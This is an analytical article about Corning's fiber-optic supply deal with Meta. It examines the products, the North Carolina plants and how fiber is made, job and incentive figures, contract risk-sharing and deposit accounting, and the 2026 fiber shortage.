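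Contour cable still needs splicing where pre-assembled cable is impractical, and the time savings there are less certain. Gabela says bundles that peel open by hand cut preparation time by 30%. But the Fiber Optic Association, which trains technicians, has heard that flexible ribbons take 50% to 100% longer to splice than stiff ones. That report is secondhand and not specific to Corning, but slower splicing could offset some or all of the time Contour saves in preparation.

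### Rival products

Corning's individual products have close competitors. Another company, US Conec, designed the MMC connector, and Molex sells assemblies with it, advertising the same threefold gain over the MPO. Flexible ribbons are also available elsewhere. *DuctSaver Rollable Ribbon Cable* describes ribbons that roll up to fit more fiber into a duct, much as Corning's do. Meta could therefore probably get similar connectors and dense cable from other suppliers, though perhaps not in the same quantities or from factories in North Carolina.

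The next step is multicore fiber, which has several cores inside one strand. Corning (2026) introduced a version at a conference in March with up to four times the capacity per strand and the same 190-micrometer diameter as Contour. Corning says the multicore version can eliminate up to 75% of connectors and 60% of installation labor. Lightera (2026) showed a four-core fiber at the same conference but described it as developmental. If Meta adopts multicore fiber during the contract, it could need far fewer fiber miles for the same network, and fiber miles would become a poor measure of what Corning has supplied.

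### What the glass alone is worth

Weeks's estimate of 8 million fiber miles for Louisiana equals about 12.9 million kilometers. For that much bare fiber alone to cost $6 billion, Corning would have to charge $466 per kilometer, or $750 per mile. Corning's data sheets list no prices and refer buyers to a sales representative, so the next table uses assumed prices. The last column assumes that the whole contract requires five times the Louisiana quantity, because it covers other sites too.

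| Assumed price per kilometer | 8 million miles | 40 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $64 million | $322 million |
| $10 | $129 million | $644 million |
| $25 | $322 million | $1.6 billion |
| $50 | $644 million | $3.2 billion |

Even at $50 per kilometer, the fiber for Louisiana would cost 11% of the contract's ceiling. Most of the contract's value would then have to come from turning fiber into cable, from connectors and other hardware, or from fiber for other sites. If the quantity were five times as large, fiber would cost 5% of the ceiling at $5 per kilometer and 54% at $50.

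The products give some reason to expect that cable and connectors make up a large share of the agreement's value. Glass makes up only 8% of the cross-section of the 3,456-fiber Contour cable and about a fifth of its weight. Each pre-assembled cable also needs precisely made connectors at both ends, and short cables have many connectors per mile of fiber. On the January call, Weeks said that the world had enough ordinary fiber to meet demand, and that Corning was expanding to make its "new high-density products in fiber, cable, and connectivity".

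Even if the price of bare fiber is low, Contour fiber could still contribute significantly to the contract's value. Corning may charge much more for it than for ordinary fiber, and can recover its development cost through the price of the finished cable. The calculation also cannot separate cable from connectors or show which earns Corning more profit.

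## The North Carolina factories and how they make fiber and cable

Corning makes its North Carolina fiber at two plants, in Wilmington and Concord. It turns fiber into cable at five more, in Hickory, Newton and Winston-Salem, Corning spokesman John Arwood told Manufacturing Dive. The Hickory plant, where Meta is the anchor customer, can therefore make only as much cable as the supply from the fiber plants allows.

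### Making the glass

Melting sand, the usual way to make glass, would leave far too many impurities. Even traces of iron or copper absorb light. Corning instead uses outside vapor deposition, which builds the glass from a vaporized silicon compound. Most metal impurities stay behind when the compound evaporates, so the vapor is extremely pure. The result is a solid glass cylinder known as a blank or preform:

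1. A burner turns the vapor into microscopic glass particles, or soot, which stick to a rotating rod. The burner moves back and forth, adding a thin layer with each pass.
2. For the core, the machine mixes a germanium compound into the vapor. This is what makes light slower in the core than in the cladding.
3. Workers remove the rod, leaving a porous white cylinder. They heat it in chlorine gas to drive out water, which would absorb light at some of the wavelengths in use.
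4. At about 1,500 degrees Celsius, the particles fuse into clear glass and the hole left by the rod closes.

Manufacturers often deposit the glass in two rounds. They first make the core with a little cladding around it, stretch that into a thinner rod, and then deposit the remaining cladding on top. The core takes up about 0.5% of the finished fiber's cross-section, so nearly all the glass is cladding.

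Each blank takes many hours to make because the soot builds up in thin layers and then has to dry and fuse. To make much more glass, a plant needs more burners, furnaces, and equipment to supply gases and clean the exhaust.

### Drawing, coating and testing

Workers hang the blank at the top of a tower several stories high. A furnace heats the blank's lower end to about 2,000 degrees Celsius, and machinery at the bottom of the tower pulls the softened glass down into a thread. The core and cladding keep the same proportions as they shrink. A gauge measures the thread continuously, and the machinery pulls faster if the thread is too thick or slower if it is too thin.

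The fiber has to cool before it is coated with liquid plastic, which is one reason the towers are so tall. Ultraviolet lamps then harden the plastic almost instantly. Contour's thinner coating leaves less room for error at this stage.

A blank 10 centimeters wide has 640,000 times the cross-section of the glass in a fiber, so each meter of it yields 640 kilometers of fiber. At 20 meters per second, a plausible commercial speed, drawing that length takes about nine hours. A tower running nonstop at this speed would make about 390,000 miles a year. Drawing Weeks's 8 million miles for Louisiana would take 20 such towers a year and use about 350 metric tons of glass. Real towers stop to change blanks and after the fiber breaks, though some run faster.

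The fiber then goes through a proof test, in which a machine winds all of it from one spool to another while pulling on it with a force of about 8.5 newtons, roughly the weight of a two-pound bag of flour. Any seriously weak point breaks in the factory instead of in a customer's duct. Technicians also check the fiber's dimensions and send light through it to measure how much is lost.

### Turning fiber into cable

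At the cable plant, machines color the strands so installers can tell them apart, then join them into ribbons of 12. Other machines bundle the ribbons with strengthening rods and water-blocking materials, and push hot plastic around the bundle to form the jacket. A kilometer of the 3,456-fiber Contour cable uses the fiber from more than five one-meter blanks.

For pre-assembled cable, workers strip the ends, glue the fibers into a ferrule, polish the glass and test each connection. These steps may not happen at Hickory, and Corning could send some of Meta's cable to its plants in Texas or Mexico to have connectors added.

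### Which steps are costly or slow to expand

Fiber plants seem to cost more to expand than cable plants. In 2017, the North Carolina Department of Commerce announced that Corning would spend $109 million expanding its fiber plant in Midland, the site Corning calls Concord, and $67 million on a new cable plant in Newton. The two projects were to create almost the same number of jobs, 200 for fiber and 210 for cable, according to the department's *Job Development Investment Grant 2025 Annual Report*.

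The gap is also large in the latest projects. Corning will spend $585 million at Wilmington but at most $267.9 million on the new cable plant at Hickory. Prysmian's fiber and glass expansion in the same county as Hickory will cost more than $1 billion, according to the North Carolina Department of Commerce's *Governor Stein Announces $1 Billion Expansion for Prysmian’s Claremont Facility* (2026). But these announcements don't give capacities in fiber miles, so the larger projects may cost more simply because they will produce more.

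Corning's previous project in Hickory is the best guide to how long a new cable plant takes to build. Catawba County's *Corning Expands Investment, Jobs at Trivium Corporate Center* describes a $150 million cable expansion, announced in September 2021, at a business park in the city. According to Lightwave, Corning opened its campus there in March 2023. That was about 18 months after the announcement, although work on one of the campus's two factories may have started earlier.

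A fiber plant probably takes at least as long, since it needs towers and glassmaking equipment as well as a building. Hiring can take even longer. The Department of Commerce says in its grant report that companies often add few workers in the first year, and sometimes for several years, while they build and install equipment.

### The Hickory expansion, date by date

On October 14, 2025, Corning agreed to take the 32.92-acre Lot 11 in the Trivium Corporate Center, the same business park, free of charge. Under the terms, Corning would invest between $170 million and $267.9 million, and hire and keep at least 132 people at an average salary above $65,000, according to the Catawba County Economic Development Corporation's *Corning to expand operations in Trivium with plans to add 132 jobs* (2025).

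**January 27, 2026.** Corning and Meta announced their agreement.

On March 31, 2026, the companies held a groundbreaking ceremony for a new manufacturing facility (Corning, 2026). The building will cover more than 275,000 square feet, according to the Wire Association International's *Corning Hickory fiber plant expansion targets AI data center demand*. If it has one floor, it would take up about a fifth of the lot, leaving Corning room to build again.

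An undated Corning article about its work in Hickory still describes the plant as a future project. The companies gave no opening date in the March release. If the project keeps to the 18-month schedule in the earlier release, the plant would open around April 2027 counting from the October announcement, or in the fall of 2027 counting from the groundbreaking.

The October project and the plant for Meta are the same. Arwood told Manufacturing Dive that the Meta announcement included the Hickory project Corning had already announced. Scott Millar, who heads the county's economic development corporation, called the Meta deal "one of the primary commitments" that made the Trivium expansion possible (Ellis, *Corning plans massive Hickory expansion after $6 billion deal with Meta*). The Wire Association also links the March groundbreaking to the Trivium site and the October investment range.

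Corning is putting up a new building on a campus where it already makes cable, so the project is both a new plant and an expansion. A total of Corning's investments should include it only once. The October figures don't cover everything in the Meta agreement, because Corning also promised to expand production at its other North Carolina sites.

Millar's account suggests that Corning was counting on Meta's business before the public knew about it. The county named no customer in its October announcement, and the land and tax terms were settled before the Meta agreement became public in January.

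### Will it be the largest in the world?

According to Ellis, Weeks told CNBC that the expansion would make Hickory the largest fiber-optic plant in the world. Optics & Photonics News wrote more cautiously that it would be one of the largest cable plants in the United States.

In its article on Hickory, Corning makes the claim more carefully than Ellis did, predicting "the largest cable manufacturing operation in the world". This limits the claim to cable, and Hickory does not make the glass fiber. "Operation" could also cover several neighboring buildings instead of one plant.

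Corning does not say in any of these statements what measure the claim is based on. The measure could be floor area, number of workers, miles of cable or fiber miles, and a plant that makes very dense cable would rank much higher by fiber miles than by length of cable. Corning knows its own planned output but may have to estimate its competitors'. The claim is plausible for a company of Corning's size, but it is best described as Corning's expectation.

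About a decade ago, the North Carolina Department of Commerce already described the Concord and Wilmington fiber plants as two of the world's largest. The January release also refers to two of the world's largest fiber and cable facilities, in addition to the new one.

### The Wilmington expansion

On October 21, 2026, Corning announced that it would spend $585 million expanding its Wilmington fiber plant and add 414 jobs over five years (WWAY, *Corning announces $585 million Wilmington expansion, adding 414 jobs*, 2026). In the two days before the announcement, local officials had approved $5 million in incentives under the name "Project Pearl Two".

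The local television station's summary of the announcement does not mention Meta, and the companies did not name Wilmington in January. But the Wilmington plant could easily make fiber for Meta's cable, since it and Concord are Corning's two fiber plants in the state.

By October, though, Corning had also signed a multibillion-dollar agreement with Amazon in June and another with Verizon in September. *Amazon, Corning Strike Multibillion Dollar Deal To Add 1,000 NC Jobs* (Noffke, 2026) reports that officials did not immediately respond when asked how the Amazon deal would affect Wilmington. Corning can put fiber from the same tower into cable for any of these customers, so it would be a mistake to assign the whole $585 million to Meta, although some of the new capacity will probably serve Meta.

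### How many jobs?

In January, Weeks said the Meta agreement would support a 15% to 20% increase in Corning's employment in North Carolina and help sustain a workforce of "more than 5,000". It was unclear whether Corning already had 5,000 workers or would reach that number after the increase. The difference comes to between 100 and 170 jobs:

| If 5,000 is the workforce | Workers before | New jobs | Workers after |
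|---|---|---|---|
| Before the expansion | 5,000 | 750 to 1,000 | 5,750 to 6,000 |
| After the expansion | 4,170 to 4,350 | 650 to 830 | 5,000 |

The first row of the table is right. Corning wrote in its March release that it "currently employs more than 5,000 people" in the state, and Ellis also expected the total to rise from more than 5,000 to nearly 6,000. Since the starting number is a little over 5,000, the real figures would be slightly higher than the table's.

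Corning has been less consistent about how certain the workforce increase is. In January it said the agreement would "support" the increase, and in March it said the expansion "could" produce it. The undated article about Hickory states that the workforce "will increase by at least 15%". None of these statements includes a deadline.

The only firm number for Hickory is the 132 jobs in the local agreement. These would make up 13% to 18% of the promised increase, leaving roughly 620 to 870 jobs to come from other sites or from hiring above the minimum. The 132 figure is probably cautious, since companies can lose money by missing a target and so have good reason to promise a local government fewer jobs than they expect to create. However, the published terms do not oblige Corning to add the remaining jobs.

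Later announcements make the claim harder to check. The Amazon agreement came with 1,000 new jobs, some in Concord, Hickory and Newton, according to WSOC-TV's *New jobs coming to NC as Amazon teams up with Corning* (2026). Together with the Meta increase and the 414 jobs in Wilmington, that makes about 2,160 to 2,410 jobs, which would raise the state workforce by more than 40%. But Corning may have counted some workers in both the Meta and Amazon announcements, since a worker in Hickory may make cable for both companies. If the Amazon figure already includes the other jobs, the total could be closer to 1,000.

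An accurate count of Corning's workers in 2030 could show whether total employment had grown by as much as Corning predicted, but not how many of those jobs were due to Meta.

### Has Corning kept earlier job promises?

State records offer a better test of Corning's reliability than its press releases, because the state checks employment before it pays a job grant. The 2025 grant report includes results for four Corning projects in 2023:

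| Project | Jobs expected | Jobs certified for 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Optical headquarters | 150 | 198 |
| Cable | 205 | 249 |
| Fiber | 200 | 233 |
| "Excalibur" | 317 | 0 |

The North Carolina Department of Commerce announced the cable project, an expansion at Hickory and Winston-Salem, in 2016. The three optical projects together created 680 jobs, 23% more than expected. New workers earned an average of about $92,000 in the cable project and $88,000 in the fiber project, both well above the $65,000 minimum average for the new Hickory plant.

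The North Carolina Department of Commerce (2017) described Excalibur as a plan to make pharmaceutical glass in Durham County. Corning reported investing about $180 million there, but the state certified no new jobs and paid nothing for 2023.

The optical projects are the closer comparison for the Meta expansion, and they make the hiring forecast more believable. But the largest of them added only 249 jobs, and the Meta expansion would add three or four times as many. Corning will also be recruiting for Amazon's orders in some of the same towns.

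### What the public pays

Corning receives free land and a partial property tax refund for its new Hickory plant. Catawba County EDC values the land at $3,127,400. For five years, the county and city will also return 57.5% of the property taxes they collect on the project, up to $2,687,782 from the county and $3,102,587 from the city. Together, the land and refunds are worth at most about $8.9 million, or $67,600 for each of the 132 jobs, which is slightly more than the promised minimum average annual pay.

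In Wilmington, New Hanover County's commissioners unanimously approved a $3 million grant (Reith, 2026, *New Hanover County commissioners unanimously approve $3 million economic incentive package*). The city council added $2 million (Doherty, 2026, *Wilmington City Council approves $2 million in incentives for proposed Corning expansion*). Together, the incentives come to about $12,100 per job.

Through its job grants, the state returns to employers part of the income tax withheld from new workers' pay, usually for up to 12 years. A company normally has to keep its existing jobs before new ones count, and the state pays only after verifying the results. For the 2021 Hickory expansion, the state offered up to $2,041,200, according to Area Development's *Corning Incorporated Expands Hickory, North Carolina, Operations*. Corning is not on the list of state job grants awarded in 2025, so the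 known public support for the new plant is local.

| Project | Investment per job | Incentives | Incentives per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hickory, 2021 | $750,000 | State, up to $2.0 million | $10,200 |
| Hickory, 2025 | $1.3 million to $2.0 million | City and county, up to $8.9 million | $67,600 |
| Wilmington, 2026 | $1.4 million | City and county, $5 million | $12,100 |

The table leaves out any local incentives for the 2021 project and any state grant for Wilmington, so those two may have cost the public more than it shows. The cost per job is high for the new Hickory plant partly because the land was free and partly because the tax refund grows with the value of buildings and machinery, not the number of workers. A highly automated factory can therefore earn a large refund while creating few jobs. If Corning hires 264 people instead of 132, the cost per job falls by half.

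The Hickory agreement sets minimum levels of jobs and investment, with what the county's development corporation calls "substantial penalties" for missing them, though the announcement does not describe the penalties. The refund also partly protects the city and county, since a smaller factory would pay less tax and get less back, but the land is harder to recover once Corning has built on it.

Supporters argue that these projects strengthen the local economy for years. Hickory's mayor, Hank Guess, said the expansion would bring new opportunities and reinforce the city's position in advanced manufacturing. Randy Isenhower, who chairs the county commissioners, called Corning "an outstanding example" of how the area's development strategy works. Both were defending a deal their own governments had made, but Corning's hiring record gives their claims some support.

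Critics of such incentives generally object that companies often collect them for projects they would have built in the same place anyway, so the public gives up land and tax revenue and gains nothing. Small towns also have little bargaining power against a large employer that can threaten to go elsewhere.

The value of the deal to Hickory depends mostly on whether the incentives changed where Corning chose to build. If Corning receives the maximum refund, it will have paid about $10.1 million in property taxes over five years, of which the city and county keep $4.3 million. Subtracting the value of the land leaves them with a net gain of $1.2 million if Corning would otherwise have built elsewhere. If Corning would have come anyway, they lose the full $8.9 million in refunds and land.

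On those figures, the incentives are worth offering over a five-year period only if there is at least an 89% chance that they determine the company's decision. Over ten years, if annual tax payments stay the same, the threshold falls to about 44%. The real threshold could be higher, because machinery loses taxable value as it ages and a new factory needs public services. Wages spent locally would lower it.

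Corning had strong reasons to choose Hickory even without the incentives. It has operated in the city for nearly 50 years, already makes cable on the same campus, and has two fiber plants in the state. But Corning also builds in other states. It chose Arizona for a cable plant after an earlier agreement with AT&T, and plans for its partnership with Nvidia include Texas. The incentives may have helped Hickory compete with other sites, but demand from Meta and other customers much better explains why Corning needed a new plant. Millar attributed the expansion to Meta's commitment.

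## How the contract divides cost and risk

Corning has to pay for the Hickory plant well before it can sell any cable from it, and it will still own the plant if Meta changes its plans in the meantime. On January 28, the day after the Meta announcement, Weeks told analysts that the capacity Corning was building for customers like Meta would have little financial effect until 2027, according to Intrinsic Alpha's transcript.

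The factory will also outlast the agreement. If it opens in 2027 and Meta's payments run through 2030, Corning will sell its output to Meta for between three and four years, but cable machinery can run for much longer. After that, Corning will need another order from Meta or another buyer.

The new building alone is a fairly small risk for Corning. Its optical business kept about 21 cents of each dollar of sales as profit in the second quarter of 2026, based on Corning's *Form 10-Q* for April to June. At that margin, Corning would need about $1.3 billion of sales, or 21% of the agreement's ceiling, to recover the maximum planned investment of $267.9 million. The true figure is lower because the 21 cents already accounts for depreciation of the factories. But the cable also needs fiber, and if Corning had to recover the whole $585 million Wilmington expansion from Meta as well, it would need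 about $4 billion of sales. Other customers will share that cost, so the sales Corning needs from Meta are somewhere between the two figures.

### The tools Corning described

Weeks said on the January call that Corning seeks to share the cost and risk of expansion with its customers, through prepayments and "stringent long-term customer commitments". An analyst then asked how much of the spending customers would cover, and Ed Schlesinger, Corning's chief financial officer, gave a little more detail. Between them they mentioned four arrangements:

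- A prepayment is money the buyer hands over before delivery. Corning can spend it on the factory and usually deducts it from later bills.
- A refundable down payment is money the buyer can get back under conditions set in the contract.
- Take-or-pay makes the buyer pay for an agreed minimum, often set for each year.
- A long-term commitment is a promise to keep buying for several years. Its value depends on what the buyer owes for breaking it.

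"Refundable" could mean that Corning returns the money whatever happens, or that the buyer gets it back only by buying what it promised. Schlesinger spoke of customers getting a down payment back "through a take-or-pay mechanism", which fits the second meaning better.

Both executives were describing Corning's general practice. Schlesinger said Corning typically doesn't disclose the details of any specific agreement, and he confirmed only that some of its 2026 capital spending would be for the Meta deal. Weeks brought up prepayments and commitments right after outlining the Meta agreement, so the contract very probably includes some of these terms.

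The approach was fairly new in Corning's optical business. In October 2025, the company was still negotiating with customers over how to share investment and risk, according to Statementdog's *康寧 (GLW) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025), a Chinese-language record of that month's earnings call. By July 2026, Converge Digest was reporting that major expansions would generally require customer commitments that share the investment risk, and that Corning expected long-term agreements eventually to cover most of its optical business.

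### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are made up, and none of them is an estimate of Meta's terms.

A cable maker spends $300 million on a factory for one buyer, which plans to take $200 million of cable a year for five years. Each $100 of cable costs $60 to make, leaving $40 toward the factory. If everything goes to plan, the maker earns $400 million before the cost of the factory and $100 million after it.

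If the buyer takes only half as much, the maker earns $200 million, which does not cover the factory, so it loses $100 million. The buyer loses nothing, because it pays only for the cable it receives.

The next table adds a deposit of $150 million, a yearly minimum of $140 million, or both. With a deposit alone, the maker credits the deposit in proportion to what the buyer takes, so a buyer that takes half the cable uses up half the deposit. With both, the deposit counts toward the minimum payments. The last column shows a worse case, in which the buyer abandons the contract when the factory is finished and pays nothing more, and nobody else wants the cable.

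| Protection | Maker's result if buyer takes half | What buyer pays for cable it never receives | Maker's result if buyer walks away |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$100 million | $0 | −$300 million |
| Deposit, returned if unused | −$100 million | $0 | −$300 million |
| Deposit, kept if unused | −$25 million | $75 million | −$150 million |
| Yearly minimum | +$100 million | $200 million | −$300 million, plus a legal claim |
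| Yearly minimum and deposit kept if unused | +$100 million | $200 million | −$150 million, plus a legal claim |

A deposit that the maker must return is in effect a cheap loan. At 6% interest, holding $150 million saves the maker about $9 million a year in borrowing costs, but the deposit does not protect it from weak demand.

The yearly minimum works much better as long as the buyer keeps paying. In this example, it leaves the maker exactly as well off as if the buyer had taken everything, because the maker is paid for cable it never has to make. With a minimum of $160 million, a buyer who fell short would be more profitable than one who took the full order. Buyers can avoid paying for cable they never receive by asking for make-up rights, which let them collect the missing cable later. If this buyer eventually collected all $200 million of it, the maker would spend $120 million on production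 and end up losing $20 million.

The deposit matters most in the last column because the maker already has that money, while a minimum is only a promise to pay.

A deposit also moves some risk to the buyer, which has paid for cable from a factory that may open late or have trouble making a new product. If the manufacturer becomes insolvent, the buyer may have to seek repayment alongside other creditors. A buyer in Meta's position would therefore want something in return, such as a guaranteed share of the output or penalties for late delivery. Corning and Meta have published no such terms.

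### How Corning accounts for a deposit

When a customer pays in advance, Corning has not yet earned the cash, so it records a liability of the same amount. If the customer later receives $100 million of cable and puts $15 million of its deposit toward the bill, Corning records $100 million of revenue, collects $85 million in new cash and reduces the liability by $15 million.

Corning's *Revenue*, a note to its 2025 accounts, puts these deposits at about $1.5 billion at the end of the year, up from $1.1 billion a year earlier. Most were non-refundable, and the supply agreements behind them generally ran for up to 10 years. Corning also had about $775 million of deferred revenue, a similar liability for non-refundable payments that it records as revenue as it delivers each unit. Most of that came from customers of Hemlock, its business that makes polysilicon, the very pure silicon used in solar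 panels and computer chips. Together, these contract liabilities came to $2.3 billion.

In the second quarter of 2026, Corning recorded the $1.0 billion deposit under a long-term supply agreement. The deposit increased contract liabilities by only about $0.7 billion because Corning gave the customer a warrant in the same deal. The warrant lets the customer buy up to 15 million Corning shares at $180 each. If the shares trade at $200, the customer can make $300 million by exercising the warrant in full.

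Corning valued the warrant at $296 million on its issue date. Accounting rules treat something of value given to a customer as a price reduction, like a rebate. Corning therefore subtracted the $296 million from the new liability and added it to shareholders' equity. It will report $296 million less revenue than it bills this customer, with the reduction spread over the sales under the agreement. If those sales totaled $5 billion, for example, the warrant would amount to a discount of about 6%.

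The same customer paid another $500 million for a second warrant, on 3 million shares. This warrant was "pre-funded", meaning the customer paid almost the full price of the shares, about $167 each, in advance. The payment was an investment in Corning and did not reduce revenue, so it should not be added to the deposit.

### Who paid the $1.0 billion?

Corning does not name the customer in the filing, even in Note 12, which covers the warrants. In that note, Corning dates the warrants to May 6, 2026, and links them to a long-term partnership "to strengthen U.S. manufacturing for AI infrastructure".

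The customer is very probably Nvidia. Converge Digest lists two large optical customers that Corning announced that quarter, Nvidia and Amazon, and the Amazon agreement came in June, after the warrants. Corning called its arrangement with Nvidia a long-term partnership, and it involves expanding US factories, so both the timing and the description fit. Meta's agreement was already more than three months old by then.

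The main warrant also gives the customer a reason to stay, because it expires before the end of its three-year term if the partnership agreement ends, with some exceptions. But if demand for AI equipment fell sharply, Corning's share price would probably fall too, and the right to buy shares at $180 would be worth little just when the customer most wanted to leave. The cash deposit would keep its value.

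### Looking for Meta in the accounts

Contract liabilities rose from $2.3 billion at the end of 2025 to $2.7 billion on June 30, 2026. Corning gives enough detail to account for most of the change:

| First half of 2026 | Million dollars |
|---|---|
| Contract liabilities at the start | 2,270 |
| $1.0 billion deposit, less the warrant | +704 |
| Deposits used to pay for deliveries | −214 |
| Deferred revenue turned into revenue | −118 |
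| Everything else (calculated) | +67 |
| Contract liabilities at the end | 2,709 |

The "everything else" line would include any other new deposits, along with smaller effects such as exchange rates. Corning rounds the large deposit to the nearest $0.1 billion, so the line could be off by about $50 million either way. Even so, it is too small to include a deposit of several hundred million dollars. If Nvidia paid the $1.0 billion, Meta did not make a large deposit in the first half of 2026.

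Meta may have paid Corning before the announcement. PortfolioSavvy's *Contract with Customer, Liability, Noncurrent of CORNING INC /NY*, which compiles figures from Corning's filings, shows long-term customer deposits rising from $887 million in September 2025 to $1,335 million in December. Corning received $490 million under new contracts in all of 2025, so most of that money probably arrived in those three months. Corning seems to have been counting on Meta's business by October. But Apple had also made a large commitment to Corning by then, and Corning's solar business was signing long-term contracts too. Meta, Apple or the solar customers could have paid some or all of the money.

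Two kinds of protection would not appear in contract liabilities. One is an upfront payment that Corning deducts from the cost of the factory, which Schlesinger said it sometimes does. The other is a customer's promise to buy, which creates no liability for Corning until the customer pays something. Contract liabilities would therefore be the same whether Meta had committed to buy $5 billion of cable or almost none.

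### What Corning planned to spend

Corning expected to spend about $1.7 billion on factories, equipment and other long-lived assets in 2026. It told analysts in January that it had spent a little under $1 billion in 2025, and that much of the new money would go to the optical business. By July, according to Converge Digest, Corning had raised its plan to about $2 billion, mainly for expansions that customers were backing.

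Actual spending rose more slowly at first. Corning spent $754 million in the first half of the year, compared with $516 million a year earlier. Spending on the optical business rose faster, from $184 million to $328 million. In the third quarter, Corning spent more than $500 million, according to Zhang's *康宁Q3核心销售额同比增长19%* (2026), a Chinese-language report on its results. To reach $2 billion, it needed to spend at most about $750 million more in the fourth quarter.

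These totals may not include all the money spent on the factories. On the January call, George Notter of the investment bank Wolfe Research asked whether $1.7 billion was the gross cost or the amount left after customers paid their share. Schlesinger said it varies by contract. If a customer puts $100 million toward a $300 million factory and Corning subtracts the payment from the cost, Corning's reported spending could be $200 million. If Corning records the payment as a deposit, its reported spending is the full $300 million. Corning did not tell analysts how it treats any money from Meta.

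Deposits also make Corning's cash flow look stronger while it is building. Zhang reports that Schlesinger said agreements that share cost and risk had helped Corning raise its investment and its free cash flow at the same time. Free cash flow is roughly the cash a business generates minus its capital expenditure. By Corning's adjusted measure, it reached $2.27 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and the $1.0 billion deposit probably supplied more than 40% of that. Schlesinger's claim is fair, since Corning can use the cash to build. But Corning still has to make the products that the customer has partly paid for, and it will collect less cash when it delivers them.

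### The display-glass and Apple agreements

Weeks told investors that the new optical agreements follow a model Corning had already proved in its glass businesses. He named two examples.

The first was a group of agreements for "Gen 10.5" display glass, sheets of roughly 3 by 3.4 meters that panel makers cut into large television screens. Sheets this size are difficult to transport, so Corning makes them close to the panel factories. Corning therefore depends heavily on each nearby customer, which makes a firm commitment from that customer very valuable.

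Weeks called these agreements "extremely successful" but gave no deposits, minimums or prices. Corning's display business earned $993 million in 2025, above its target of $900 million to $950 million. The contracts may have helped, but Corning had also raised display prices by more than 10% in 2024 and hedged against a weak yen, so the profit does not show how well the contracts work when a customer needs less glass.

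The second example was Apple, which committed $2.5 billion to have all the cover glass for iPhones and Apple Watches made at Corning's plant in Kentucky, according to an October 2025 Corning release. Apple's commitment is more specific than Meta's because it names the factory and gives Corning all of Apple's demand for a particular part. If Apple sells fewer phones, Corning sells less glass, but it doesn't lose the order to a competitor. Nothing in the Meta announcement prevents Meta from buying fiber elsewhere. Neither release gives a minimum number of units.

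Fiber is also easier than phone glass to sell to another customer. Cover glass cut for an iPhone has one possible buyer, while Amazon or Verizon could use much of the cable that Corning makes for Meta. In an ordinary year, this gives Corning good alternatives if one customer cuts its order. It helps much less if many customers cut back together, as they did after the dot-com boom.

### When a buyer wants to renegotiate

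A minimum purchase gives Corning a legal claim, which is worth less than cash. In the invented example, a buyer that takes half its cable owes $200 million for the rest. Suppose the maker thinks it has an 80% chance of winning in court, expects to spend $10 million on lawyers, and fears losing future orders worth $60 million in profit. A lawsuit is then worth $90 million to the maker, so it should accept any settlement above that amount. The buyer could therefore avoid paying more than half of what it owes, even if the contract has no flaws.

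Only a few companies buy fiber on Meta's scale, so Corning would risk losing a major customer if it sued Meta to enforce the contract. A non-refundable deposit helps a supplier because the buyer would have to sue to get it back.

Hemlock, the polysilicon business that Corning now controls, faced a harsher version of this risk when it sold silicon to solar companies under long-term take-or-pay contracts and the market price then collapsed. A German subsidiary of SolarWorld stopped buying, and Hemlock sued. In 2017 a US appeals court upheld an award of about $793 million, but SolarWorld had filed for insolvency a few months earlier, so Hemlock had little hope of collecting most of it.

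Meta is far richer than SolarWorld was, so it is much less likely to be unable to pay. It is more plausible that Meta would still buy the full amount but ask to spread deliveries over more years, perhaps because its buildings were behind schedule. Corning would find this hard to refuse, and the delay could be costly. If the buyer in the example took ten years instead of five to buy the same $1 billion of cable, the maker would still earn $400 million before the cost of the factory, but money that arrives later is worth less. At a discount rate of 8% a year, those earnings are worth $319 million over five years and $268 million over ten. The factory cost $300 million, so the delay alone turns a small gain into a loss.

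An annual minimum would protect Corning from this if Corning enforced it, but a minimum for the whole contract would need a firm deadline to do the same.

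## Why Meta reserved supply in advance

A long commitment reduces Meta's flexibility, so it makes sense only if Meta doubted that it could buy the same cable later and get it on time. Weeks said on the January call that ordinary fiber was plentiful and only Corning's new dense products were short. "If we could make more of these new products, we could sell more," he said, according to Intrinsic Alpha's transcript. He was right about the dense products, but within two months ordinary fiber was no longer plentiful.

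### Prices and delivery times

The research firm CRU keeps an index of spot prices for ordinary bare fiber in China, India, Europe and the United States. A spot price is what a buyer pays for a single purchase, without a long contract. Patidar (2026), in *CRU introduces monthly optical fibre price reporting in response to market volatility*, put the index at a record low of 78.6 in March 2025, 88.7 in November 2025, 107.9 in January 2026 and 263.0 in March 2026. Ordinary fiber cost 2.4 times as much in March 2026 as in January, when Weeks called it sufficient.

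Prices in China were already rising steeply when he spoke. Ali (2026) found in *Optical fibre prices rise as preform availability tightens* that the price of ordinary fiber there rose more than 80% between November and January. Guangzhou Daily reported in November 2026 that the price had gone from under 20 yuan per kilometer in early 2025 to nearly 100 yuan by mid-2026, or about $14 at 7 yuan to the dollar. A bend-resistant type used in data centers rose from 32 yuan to 240, or about $34.

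Large customers with contracts may pay less than these prices, but Chinese makers' profits suggest that many buyers did pay them. YOFC, the largest Chinese maker, made 13 times as much profit in the first nine months of 2026 as a year earlier, on 86% more revenue.

TrendForce estimates that world supply will fall 180 million fiber kilometers short of demand in 2026, according to East Money's *机构：2026年光纤现货报价倍数攀升 数据中心需求短缺或延续至2028年* (2026). That is about 112 million fiber miles, or 14 times Weeks's figure for Louisiana. TrendForce expects supply to stay tight until at least 2028. By its count, inventories fell from four months of supply in 2024 to one month. This is firmer evidence than the estimated shortfall, which depends on price because some buyers drop out as fiber gets more expensive.

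Delivery times in the United States matter more to Meta. After the March conference, Balla (2026) reported in *Key takeaways and trends from the OFC 2026 conference* that buyers were waiting more than a year for ribbon cable, the kind Corning makes with Contour fiber. Few factories have the machines that join fibers into ribbons, and most of those machines are in Japan. US-made fiber that meets federal purchasing rules was largely sold out for 2026, with waits of more than 50 weeks.

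Both sellers and buyers of fiber warned of shortages. The Chinese maker Hengtong (2026) wrote in May that buyers who accepted the quoted price often still could not get fiber in time. Sellers gain from making customers hurry, so their warnings are weaker evidence than those of buyers. The network operator RETN, a buyer, expects fiber shortages until at least 2028, according to EconoTimes' *RETN Says AI Demand Pushed Optical Networking Prices Up About 50%* (2026). The 50% in that headline is the price increase for networking equipment, not fiber.

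### How the shortage reached ordinary fiber

Weeks treated ordinary fiber and dense products as separate markets, but manufacturers can make both with much of the same glassmaking and drawing equipment. When the price of bend-resistant fiber rose, they shifted production from ordinary fiber to it, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers are consuming fiber optic cable*.

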